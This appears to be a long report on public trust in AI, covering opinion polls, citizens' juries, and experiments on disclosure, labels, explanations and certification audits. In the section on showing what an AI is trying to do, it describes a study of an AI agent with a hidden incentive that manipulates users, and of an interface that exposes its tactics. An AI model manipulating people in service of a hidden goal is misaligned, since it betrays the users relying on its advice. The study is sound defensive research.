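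The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of adults in the same survey said they used AI chatbots. Since 49% and 67% add up to 116%, at least 16% of American adults must both use chatbots and have little or no confidence in the government as a regulator. By the same arithmetic, at least 8% both use them and doubt the companies. The true overlaps are probably larger. Many Americans seem to use AI even though they doubt the regulator, unlike the discerning users in Alalawi and colleagues' game.

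Politics explains some of the fall in confidence. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in doubting the government's ability to regulate AI. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Some respondents may have been expressing their opinion of the president, while others may have been reacting, with good reason, to a real change in policy. Answers to the survey question don't show which respondents were doing which.

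A CNBC and Generation Lab survey published in August 2026 asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). A majority distrusted each of the nine AI company heads listed, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. Alex Karp of Palantir ranked last, with 81% distrusting him, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft ranked first, with 35% trusting him.

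The percentages for Nadella, 35% and 65%, add up to 100, so people who had barely heard of him apparently had to pick a side. This may have inflated distrust of less famous executives. About 76% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, compared with roughly 70% for Sam Altman of OpenAI. The order was reversed in a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters, which the consultancy Veleonis published as *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Negative views outnumbered positive ones by 33 points for Amodei and 51 points for Altman. The comparison is rough because the voters were a different group and gave their general opinion of each man, but it suggests that some executives rank as more distrusted partly because they are less well known.

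Veleonis also asked voters which of eight large technology and AI companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google led with 10%, and 59% chose none of them or were unsure. The firm advises clients on public opinion and has an interest in presenting distrust as a business problem. Still, its finding is close to that of Pew, which has no such interest.

### Why countries differ

Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than people in any other country covered by a recent 30-country survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI data from a Stanford University institute, includes the survey, which the polling company Ipsos carried out among 23,216 adults in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 31% in the United States, 32% in Japan, 33% in Hungary and 39% in Britain.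 It was highest in Singapore, at 81%, followed by Indonesia, at 76%.

Workers show a similar divide between countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. Overall, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly and trust was between 40% and 48%.

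One explanation is that people who use AI find that it works and come to trust it. The workplace figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit if people used AI because they already trusted it. The survey was also online, and its respondents in poorer countries were more urban and better educated than the general population. Stanford HAI cites population-wide figures showing that AI use rises with national income. If people in rich countries use AI more but trust it less, experience can't be the main reason for the gap. However, the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, so sampling alone doesn't explain them either.

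Another explanation is confidence in institutions. People who think the government is competent will expect it to regulate AI competently, and may then feel safer using AI. The swing in opinion between American parties supports this, since views of the government as an AI regulator changed when the people in charge did. The workplace survey also offers some support. In India, between 85% and 90% of employees said their organisation supported AI strategy, training and governance, and trust was high. Workers in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least support for AI training and less confidence in how their employers governed AI. But general optimism might lead people to rate both their employer and the technology favourably.

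A third possibility is that people in some countries don't feel free to criticise their government, even to an online pollster. This could raise some of the figures, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Chile and Mexico, where people criticise their governments freely, both recorded 67%, well above every country in western Europe and North America in the survey. China isn't among the 30 countries with a figure for trust in government regulation, so the ranking doesn't depend on it. It may matter more that people in some countries are readier to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which raises every measure that counts agreement.

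Trust may also depend partly on whether people expect to benefit from AI. In the Ipsos survey, 33% of Americans thought AI would make their jobs better, compared with 40% worldwide and higher shares in China and parts of Southeast Asia. People who expect a technology to benefit them have a reason to hope that it is well managed.

Trust in AI regulation differs among European Union countries, even though the same strict law, the AI Act, applies to all of them. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) almost as much as their own government (44%). Within the EU, Germany and the Netherlands were among the most trusting countries, and Greece and Italy were among the least. Most of the Act's duties were not yet in force, so people were probably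 giving their opinion of the EU and of regulation in general. The survey therefore can't show whether the Act has made anyone's trust more accurate.

### What people want from oversight

British polling has the most detailed evidence on which powers people want a regulator to have. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI regulation, polled a representative sample of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, describes the results as the institute's associate director:

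| Question or proposal | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| Important that AI is regulated independently | 89% |
| Power to halt use and distribution of AI tools that cause harm | 89% |
| Power to remove harmful tools from public access | 85% |
| Mandatory safety testing | 82% |
| No launch until a product is proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% |
| Important to keep up with other countries, even with lighter rules | 38% |

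The first row is often shortened to "89% want an independent regulator", which is slightly different from saying that independent regulation is important. Respondents could have had in mind a new AI agency, an existing watchdog or any arrangement that keeps companies from assessing themselves. Only 1% said independent regulation was not at all important.

An institute that favours regulation wrote these questions, and it is easy to agree that products should be safe. But an earlier and larger survey had similar results. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, by the research organisation NatCen, describes how it questioned members of a randomly recruited panel in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that nearly nine in ten of more than 3,500 people thought it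 important that government or regulators could stop the use of AI products that posed a risk of serious harm. More than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

In that survey, 72% also said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points from 2022–23. This is the closest that polling comes to supporting governments' promise that regulation will lead to trust. But comfort is a doubtful goal. Nobody asked whether people would still be comfortable if the regulator never enforced the law, or if companies routinely passed tests that were too easy, which would show whether they resemble those discerning users.

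Most Americans likewise want more transparency and regulation. Quinnipiac found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it, up from 69% a year earlier. Disclosure is popular almost everywhere, and in the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of people worldwide said companies should have to disclose when they use AI.

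Americans agree less about who should regulate AI. In the CNBC and Generation Lab survey of young adults, 40% said the federal government should set the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body and 8% wanted no regulation. Among the voters in Veleonis's survey, 58% favoured more federal regulation of AI and 83% didn't trust Congress to regulate it responsibly, so at least 41% held both views.

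Someone can consistently believe that Congress is beholden to technology companies and still want AI regulated, either because they think having no rules would be worse or because they want an agency or the courts to do the work. In the late 2025 British poll, 84% of respondents had a related concern, that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. For people with these concerns, a regulator's independence is its main attraction, because it would protect the regulator from both companies and ministers.

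The polls had little visible effect on British legislation. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour party had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months later it had not proposed a bill, and in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" in favour of rules for specific areas. Parker thinks the government is out of step with the public. Ministers could reply that people who support a law when a pollster mentions it may care far more about other things when they vote, which a poll only about AI can't measure.

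### What happens when people hear the evidence

Most respondents answer a poll in seconds, and many know little about the subject. When Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, 46% chose "don't know enough". Citizens' juries try to address this by giving a small, varied group of people several days to hear and question experts and discuss the matter before voting.

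In 2019, two citizens' juries in Britain considered how much explanation people should get when AI makes a decision about them. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned them with a health research centre in Manchester. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, shortlisting job applicants and making decisions in criminal justice. For each, they chose between a highly accurate system that gave no explanation, a less accurate one that gave a full explanation, and a compromise between the two.

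In the two medical cases, the jurors preferred accuracy. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis could do great harm and that better systems would make the health service more efficient. For jobs and criminal justice, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. A rejected applicant who knows the reason can do better next time, and people who can see how a system reaches its decisions are more likely to spot bias.

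Unlike people answering opinion polls, the jurors had to give something up. Three-quarters of Americans agree that businesses should be more transparent, but the poll question involved no trade-off. Most British jurors decided they could do without an explanation after hearing that it could mean more missed strokes. Their choice also suggests that a single transparency rule for every use of AI would serve the public badly, which fits the earlier finding by Smith and colleagues that users want different information for different tasks.

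Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country. The organisers also set the choices, and they built in a trade-off between accuracy and explanation that doesn't always exist, since a simple system that people can follow is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one. The jurors weren't choosing between having a doctor and not having one, so their votes don't contradict the finding that 81% of Americans want both a human and an AI to read their scans.

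The juries had a modest practical effect. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, which drew on the jurors' views and tells organisations to fit the explanation to the setting and to what is at stake. The guidance is not legally binding, but the jurors had more influence on this regulator's advice than the much larger polls had on a British AI bill.

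### How to read low trust

The wording of a question can change the answer by more than a year of events does. Pollsters asked Americans about their government as a regulator of AI in several ways, with very different results:

| Poll | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, March–April 2025, in Stanford HAI | Government regulating AI responsibly | 31% trust |
| Pew, spring 2025, in Stanford HAI | Government regulating AI effectively | 44% trust, 47% distrust |
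| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 5% high, 20% some, 67% little or none |
| Veleonis, May 2026, voters only | Congress regulating AI responsibly | 83% distrust |

The first two polls took place within months of each other, so opinion probably didn't move by 13 points in between. The third gives a trust figure of 5% or 25%, depending on whether "some" confidence counts as trust. A minister or campaigner could therefore accurately quote figures as different as 44% and 5%.

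Results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". When Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 74% said no. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey covering all 50 states, offered "not sure" as an answer when it asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Only 41% said "not far enough", 27% said "too far" and about a third were not sure. The alternatives offered also matter. When Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advances in science and medicine and protecting industries through regulation, 58% chose the advances. The 89% of British adults who want products proved safe before launch were thinking about harm to people, and might well have chosen the advances too.

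Trends have the same problem. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup, which asks about AI's effect on society, found that the share expecting more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025, mainly because older people had become less worried. Both findings could be right, as they cover different years and questions, but neither shows that trust is simply collapsing or recovering.

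Even a perfectly worded question measures only what people say, and stated trust is a poor guide to how much people rely on AI, as the growth in its use shows. People may also misjudge their ability to tell when AI has misled them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% of the youngest adults, born between 1997 and 2008, were at least somewhat confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated fake, but 38% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. Among the oldest group, 21% were confident and 12% had shared one. These figures don't show which group is better at spotting fakes, because young people probably share more videos and people who never discover their mistake can't report it.

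Low trust may also be justified. Quinnipiac's pollsters called the public's scepticism about AI information reassuring when they published their 2025 results, The Hill reported. A chatbot that answers most questions well and some badly, in the same confident tone, deserves trust only some of the time, which is the answer about half of Americans gave. Checking its answers would help people learn when to trust it, but only 20% of the 1,036 US adults surveyed in July and August 2026 for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

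The same doubt applies to trust in institutions. If the US government has done little to regulate AI, the 67% of Americans with little or no confidence in it may be right, and a publicity campaign that lowered the figure to 50% would make public opinion less accurate. Pollsters could better measure warranted trust by asking people how often a particular chatbot is right about, say, benefits rules, and comparing their guesses with its tested accuracy. The comparison is harder for governments because someone would first have to establish how well each one regulates AI.

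## Experiments on disclosure, labels and explanations

Experiments can show whether telling people about AI changes how much they trust it. Researchers show two randomly chosen groups the same article, image or decision, tell only one group that AI was involved, and compare the groups' answers to questions about trust. Polls can't show this, because people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many other ways.

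People who learn more might simply trust more, or they might come closer to O'Neill's aim of trusting only the trustworthy. Many experiments can't show which happens, because all participants judge material of the same quality.

### Admitting to using AI

People tend to trust someone less after learning that she used AI in her work. In 13 experiments described in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently put less trust in professors, managers, analysts, creative workers and investment funds that disclosed their use of AI than in those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants. It also reports that students trusted a professor 16% less if they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients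 trusted graphic designers 20% less.

All of these figures measure trust in the person or firm using AI, not in the AI itself. A student may believe that the software grades accurately and still think less of a professor who leaves the grading to it. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear, so dislike of algorithms can't be the whole explanation.

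Schilke and Reimann explain the effect of disclosure in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. People expect a professor's or a manager's work to involve human effort and judgment, and disclosure reveals that some of it didn't. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who had concerns wrote that it was unusual, that she was avoiding her own job, or that it was insincere in a process that decides people's futures.

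They then asked 94 other people to imagine working in a warehouse whose managing director had sent a colleague a dismissal notice. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw a loading symbol and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. Participants who saw the disclosure also rated him as less typical, less committed and less authentic. The researchers measured these impressions but didn't vary them, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that disclosure lowers trust than that these impressions are the reason.

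Whether the director deserved to lose trust is a separate question. Using ChatGPT to dismiss someone may be a fair sign of how much he cares about his staff. Students' loss of trust is a sensible response to useful information if AI gives them worse feedback than their professor would, but may be little more than prejudice if the feedback is just as good.

This loss of trust is also hard to avoid through careful wording. Trust still fell when people said they used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so people who obeyed a law requiring everyone to disclose would still lose trust.

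People lose more trust when a third party exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. Suppose that disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20 points, exposure lowers it by 40, and undetected use has no effect. The designer would lose less trust on average by hiding her use of AI if the chance of exposure were below one in two. If it were one in ten, she would lose an average of 4 points by hiding it. A disclosure rule that is not enforced therefore mostly penalises people who are honest. Schilke and Reimann argue in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article on the University of Arizona's website, that the threat of exposure can persuade people to comply with a disclosure rule if it is strictly enforced.

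Disclosure helped in at least one case. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which people read abstracts of research papers. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written it. A disclosure removed that uncertainty and made the abstract seem more trustworthy, although readers still gave the lowest ratings for quality and trust to abstracts written entirely by AI. Disclosing AI use may reduce trust less where readers already suspect it, since they no longer assume that work without a disclosure was done entirely by a human. If so, the loss of trust could shrink as AI use becomes normal, but Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this will happen.

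### Labels on articles and arguments

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested whether labeling a text as AI-generated makes people doubt it, and whether the label makes the text's arguments less persuasive. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults, drawn from a random sample of postal addresses, an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Some participants read only about the policy's benefits, while others also read about its costs. For about half of all participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a line naming ChatGPT as its author.

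The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about basic income, but had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

Unfamiliarity with generative AI probably caused part of the loss of belief. Before reading the article, half of the participants saw a short, neutral description of generative AI and how news organisations use it. The label still lowered perceived accuracy in this group, but by 0.16 points less than in the other half. More people have used AI since 2024, so the same label might have a smaller effect today.

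*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) mainly examined whether labels change how persuasive a message is. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They chose topics on which few people had firm views, so that the messages would have a good chance of persuading participants. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

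The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but support rose about as much among those who saw the label as among those who did not. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). These results are hard to reconcile with the label removing more than about a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

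The finding on accuracy differs from Wang and colleagues' finding, perhaps because the American label described the author as an *expert* AI model, which sounds like a recommendation. Many participants may also have suspected AI without being told, since 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message. More importantly, labels did little to change opinions about a policy in both experiments.

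A label meant only to tell people what they are reading succeeds if they believe it, even if the message remains just as persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and someone persuaded by a sound argument need not change her mind when she learns that a machine wrote it. But legislators have little reason to be confident that labels will protect voters from AI propaganda, as some supporters of the European Union's labelling rules hope.

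News organisations face an awkward choice about how much detail to disclose about their use of AI, because readers may want details that lower their trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that disclosing AI use tends to reduce trust in news and elsewhere, though results in advertising are mixed. It also cites focus groups that wanted more information about substantial uses of AI than a bare label provides. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), however, forty people read political and lifestyle stories with a detailed disclosure, a one-line disclosure or none. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both kinds made readers check the sources more often.

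A study of forty readers is too small to settle newsroom policy, but its finding on source-checking matters more than its finding on trust. Readers who check an article's sources can find out whether it is right, and their trust will then depend partly on its quality. An editor who considered only trust would conclude that the one-line disclosure had achieved nothing, and would overlook its effect on source-checking.

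### Whether labels help people tell true from false

Labels on images have a clearer effect on belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Every label tested made people believe the posts less. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small shift compared with how widely people's answers varied. Labels describing the image as manipulated or false lowered it by 0.27 and 0.23 respectively. In the second experiment, a label saying both that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

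Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. People may share an image because it is funny or fits their politics, whether or not they think it is accurate.

All the posts in these experiments were misleading, so a participant who disbelieved every labelled post would have appeared to be an excellent judge. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by including true claims too. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, six of each kind in the table below. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

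| Type of post | How labels affected correct judgments |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More correct (82.1% to 84.9%) |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer correct |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer correct |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

People seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of a label as a sign that the claim was true. This helps them reject false stories with AI images, but it also leads them to doubt true stories with AI images and to believe false ones with real photographs. A propagandist could benefit from labels by putting a false caption on a real, unlabeled old photo.

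To measure the overall effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated each person's sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true claims the person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims she accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero, whether she believes nearly everything or nearly nothing. So becoming more suspicious of all claims doesn't improve her score.

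Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A reader with no bias towards belief or doubt would accept about 59% of true claims and 41% of false ones without labels, and about 58% and 42% with them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant. The 0.41 average includes the group that saw wrong labels, although sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the two groups that saw labels. Labels clearly didn't improve people's judgement in this experiment, though it would be rash to conclude that they make it worse.

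Focus group participants expected labels to help them avoid deception. Neither their expectation nor the popularity of disclosure in polls is good evidence that disclosure will improve people's judgment.

In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, conducted a meta-analysis of experiments on AI misinformation. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Labels modestly reduced the credibility of content on average, but the effect varied so widely that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work for the panel, add in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that a badly designed label can have no effect or backfire.

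They report better results for brief information given beforehand, such as a reminder that AI systems make mistakes and a prompt to think about accuracy. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Those figures concern false content, however, and the findings of Höltervennhoff and colleagues are a reason to ask how the same reminders affect belief in true content.

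### Explanations that persuade too well

An explanation gives people something a label doesn't, the reasons for an answer, and they could use those reasons to spot mistakes. In practice, reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model, and explanations made them rely more on its answers whether these were correct or not. When the model was wrong, participants' own accuracy depended on what came with its answer:

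| What accompanied the model's wrong answer | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 17.2% |
| Neither explanation nor sources | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Sources only | 31.8% |

Sources alone helped people resist wrong answers, but most of the benefit disappeared when an explanation was included. Participants spent longer on the task when they had sources, especially if the model was wrong, which suggests that some of them were checking. But sources alone did less to help people accept correct answers, and irrelevant or broken links might make an answer look better supported than it is.

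A made-up example shows how explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions. An adviser at a charity decides whether each of 100 people qualifies for a benefit. A chatbot suggests yes or no for each person and is correct in 75 cases. When the adviser rejects a suggestion, she gives the opposite answer, so she is right if the suggestion was wrong.

| What the chatbot provides | Right suggestions she follows (of 75) | Wrong suggestions she follows (of 25) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
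|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 10 | 70 | 60 + 15 = 75 |
| Answer with explanation | 66 | 16 | 82 | 66 + 9 = 75 |
| Answer with useful sources | 64 | 6 | 70 | 64 + 19 = 83 |

With explanations, she follows 12 more suggestions, six right and six wrong, so she makes just as many mistakes as before. If her manager asked, she would probably say that she trusted the chatbot more, and the manager might conclude that the explanations were working. With useful sources instead, she still follows 70 suggestions, as she did without either, but gets eight more decisions right. A manager who looked only at how many suggestions she followed would think the sources had done nothing.

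More generally, let *a* be the share of suggestions that are right. If an explanation raises the share of right suggestions she follows by *r* and the share of wrong ones by *w*, her accuracy changes by

*ar* − (1 − *a*)*w*

In the example, *r* is 8 percentage points and *w* is 24, and the two terms cancel because the chatbot is right three times as often as it is wrong. If it were right 90% of the time, the same increases would lead her to make 7.2 more correct decisions when its suggestions were right and 2.4 fewer when they were wrong. Relying on a system indiscriminately can therefore improve decisions if the system is accurate enough.

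Counting decisions this way treats all mistakes as equally bad. Even with the better chatbot, the adviser would be worse off overall if following a wrong suggestion did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Where a wrong suggestion could cause a drastic failure, that ratio could be far higher, and an explanation that raised average accuracy could make the worst outcome more likely.

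Explanations have other uses, of course, such as helping people to appeal against a decision, and an experiment on reliance doesn't measure those benefits.

### Showing people what an AI is trying to do

Disclosure can lower trust that people shouldn't have had. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes the manipulative tactics of an AI agent with a hidden incentive. People who had the interface gave the agent an average rating of 3.51 for good intentions, compared with 5.02 among people who didn't. They trusted the agent less to use its abilities on their behalf, though they didn't necessarily think it less competent.

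The timing of disclosure seems to have mattered. At the end, the researchers told both groups about the agent's real incentive, but the group that had already seen its tactics exposed still rated its advice lower than the other group did. If regulators require disclosure of manipulation only after the event, some of its effects may remain.

These participants were right to become suspicious, so the result is more encouraging than a simple fall in trust would be. But both groups dealt with a manipulative agent, so we can't tell from the comparison how people would treat an honest one monitored by the same interface. Both groups also came to trust AI in general less. Meeting one manipulative agent is some reason to be more careful with the next, but it could also lead people to reject a system that deserves their trust.

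### Repetition, stakes and expert readers

Short experiments measure people's first reaction to a disclosure, but policy depends more on how people react after seeing many of them. Wang and colleagues showed each person only one article, and note that repeated labels could have different effects. People might stop noticing the labels, as they do with cookie notices, or they might gradually learn which labels predict mistakes, which is possible only if they find out when the AI was wrong. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, someone who has read 200 good explanations from it has mainly learned that she doesn't need to read them.

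The stakes in these experiments are also low. Höltervennhoff and colleagues paid participants £2.86 each for a survey that took about ten minutes, and participants didn't risk money, a job or medical treatment by believing a false post. With more at risk, people might check more carefully, which would make explanations more useful than they appear in these experiments. They might also judge anyone who disclosed AI use more harshly. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty for disclosure to grow with the stakes, and note that their participants were judging strangers. A patient who has known her doctor for years might react differently to learning that he uses AI.

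The evidence is also overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and Western Europe, according to Valenzuela and Herasimenka. Polls show that people there trust AI less than people in much of Asia do. A label that people in Britain take as a warning might seem like a recommendation in a country where most people admire the technology.

These experiments mainly measure how a disclosure affects the person who reads it, but many disclosures also affect people who never read them. If a journalist reads a company's safety report and notices that an important test is missing, the company may run the test and fix any problems it finds, which would make thousands of customers safer. An experiment that gave the same report to 1,000 of those customers and measured their trust might find no effect.

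## Experiments on audits, certificates and news of failure

A certificate reduces an audit to a mark that people can take in at a glance, which suits those who will never read a safety report. What Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust depends on this kind of evidence. But the mark doesn't show whether the auditors spent six months on the system or an afternoon.

### How much a label raises trust

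In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) used a real Swiss label for digital services. To earn it, a company must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In an online survey, 302 Swiss adults chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as screening job applicants. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same systems again as if both had earned it.

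With the label, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 out of 100 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels raise trust more where the stakes are high. That may be partly an effect of the scale, since people who start at 67 have less room to go up. The rise was about 18% of the distance left to 100 for high-stakes uses and 20% for low-stakes ones. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the rise could have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

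The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who were keen on labels but wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company. Eleven said the security criteria covered what they expected, but only two said this of the criteria for "fair user interaction". Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". This warning is reasonable because the label's reliability criteria cover matters such as keeping the service running, while a job applicant could easily take "reliable" to mean that the AI picks the right people.

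In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with comparison groups. In the largest, with 846 people in Britain, a certification label raised trust by between 0.8 and 1 point on a seven-point scale, and the stakes made no significant difference. The comparison group read that its system "has not received a certification label", so some of the gap may be distrust caused by that statement.

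In an earlier experiment with 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, although it contained no extra evidence that the system followed them. Labels also raised scores on a scale that included the statement that a program that screens job applicants "cares about my well-being", a claim no audit could establish.

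Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the issuing institution. A seal from an unknown body may not help because people must also decide whether to trust that body.

### Who does the checking

People seem to care who carried out the check. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) showed made-up certificates with varying features to 203 Germans to find out which features made an AI application seem more trustworthy. The certifying organisation mattered most. How often the certifier repeated the check and which criteria it used mattered moderately, and self-certification by a company had a negligible effect. For high-risk uses, participants gave more weight to a certificate for the application itself than to one for the company's development process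 or management.

In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a conference in 2026, participants likewise rewarded firms for being audited but valued self-audits less than outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of leading AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to self-assessment and even to direct testing by government. Their preference for independent experts over government fits the low confidence in government that Pew found.

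Preferring an outside auditor is sensible, but independence is only one part of a good audit. In survey experiments with 2,000 Americans, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, found that the way officials conducted a post-election audit affected confidence much more than what the audit found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. This can be reasonable, because a careful audit that finds 20 miscounted votes is better evidence of a sound election than a careless one that finds none. Voters have strong party loyalties, however, so people may judge audits of software differently.

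### Whether trust follows the quality of the check

The main objection to labels is that they can raise trust just as much when the check behind them was poor. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 60 are sound and 40 are not. A careful auditor certifies 57 of the sound systems and 4 of the unsound ones, so about 93% of certified systems are sound. A careless auditor certifies all 60 sound systems and 36 of the unsound ones, so 62.5% of certified systems are sound, barely more than the 60% expected from picking systems at random.

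If *s* is the share of sound systems that pass and *u* is the share of unsound ones that pass, then

odds that a certified system is sound = odds before the check × *s*/*u*

The careful auditor's label multiplies the odds by 9.5 and the careless auditor's by 1.1. Someone whose trust rises by the same amount in both cases trusts the careless auditor's label far too much. The difference comes almost entirely from *u*, which customers rarely see because auditors have no reason to advertise the bad systems they passed.

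Auditors can also have a reason to let *u* rise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses outside reviews of whether an AI company follows its own safety framework, its plan for handling severe risks. Reviewers want to keep large clients, especially in a market with few of them, and may pass a company that should fail. They also have a reason to be strict, since companies tend to seek out auditors with good reputations. But lenient reviews will hurt an auditor's reputation only if someone eventually discovers its mistakes.

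Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came close to testing whether people respond to the strength of a check. They asked 520 people to imagine handing part of an inheritance to a financial adviser. One group had an AI adviser with no stated check, another had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and a third had one that was mathematically proven to take the client's preferences into account. The rest had a certified human adviser.

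A proof of this kind is much stronger than a test, because it can establish that the system will never recommend a risky portfolio to any client who asks for a safe one, while testers can try only a limited number of cases. Yet the kind of check had almost no effect on trust, although the median sum that people invested was higher with the adviser checked by proof.

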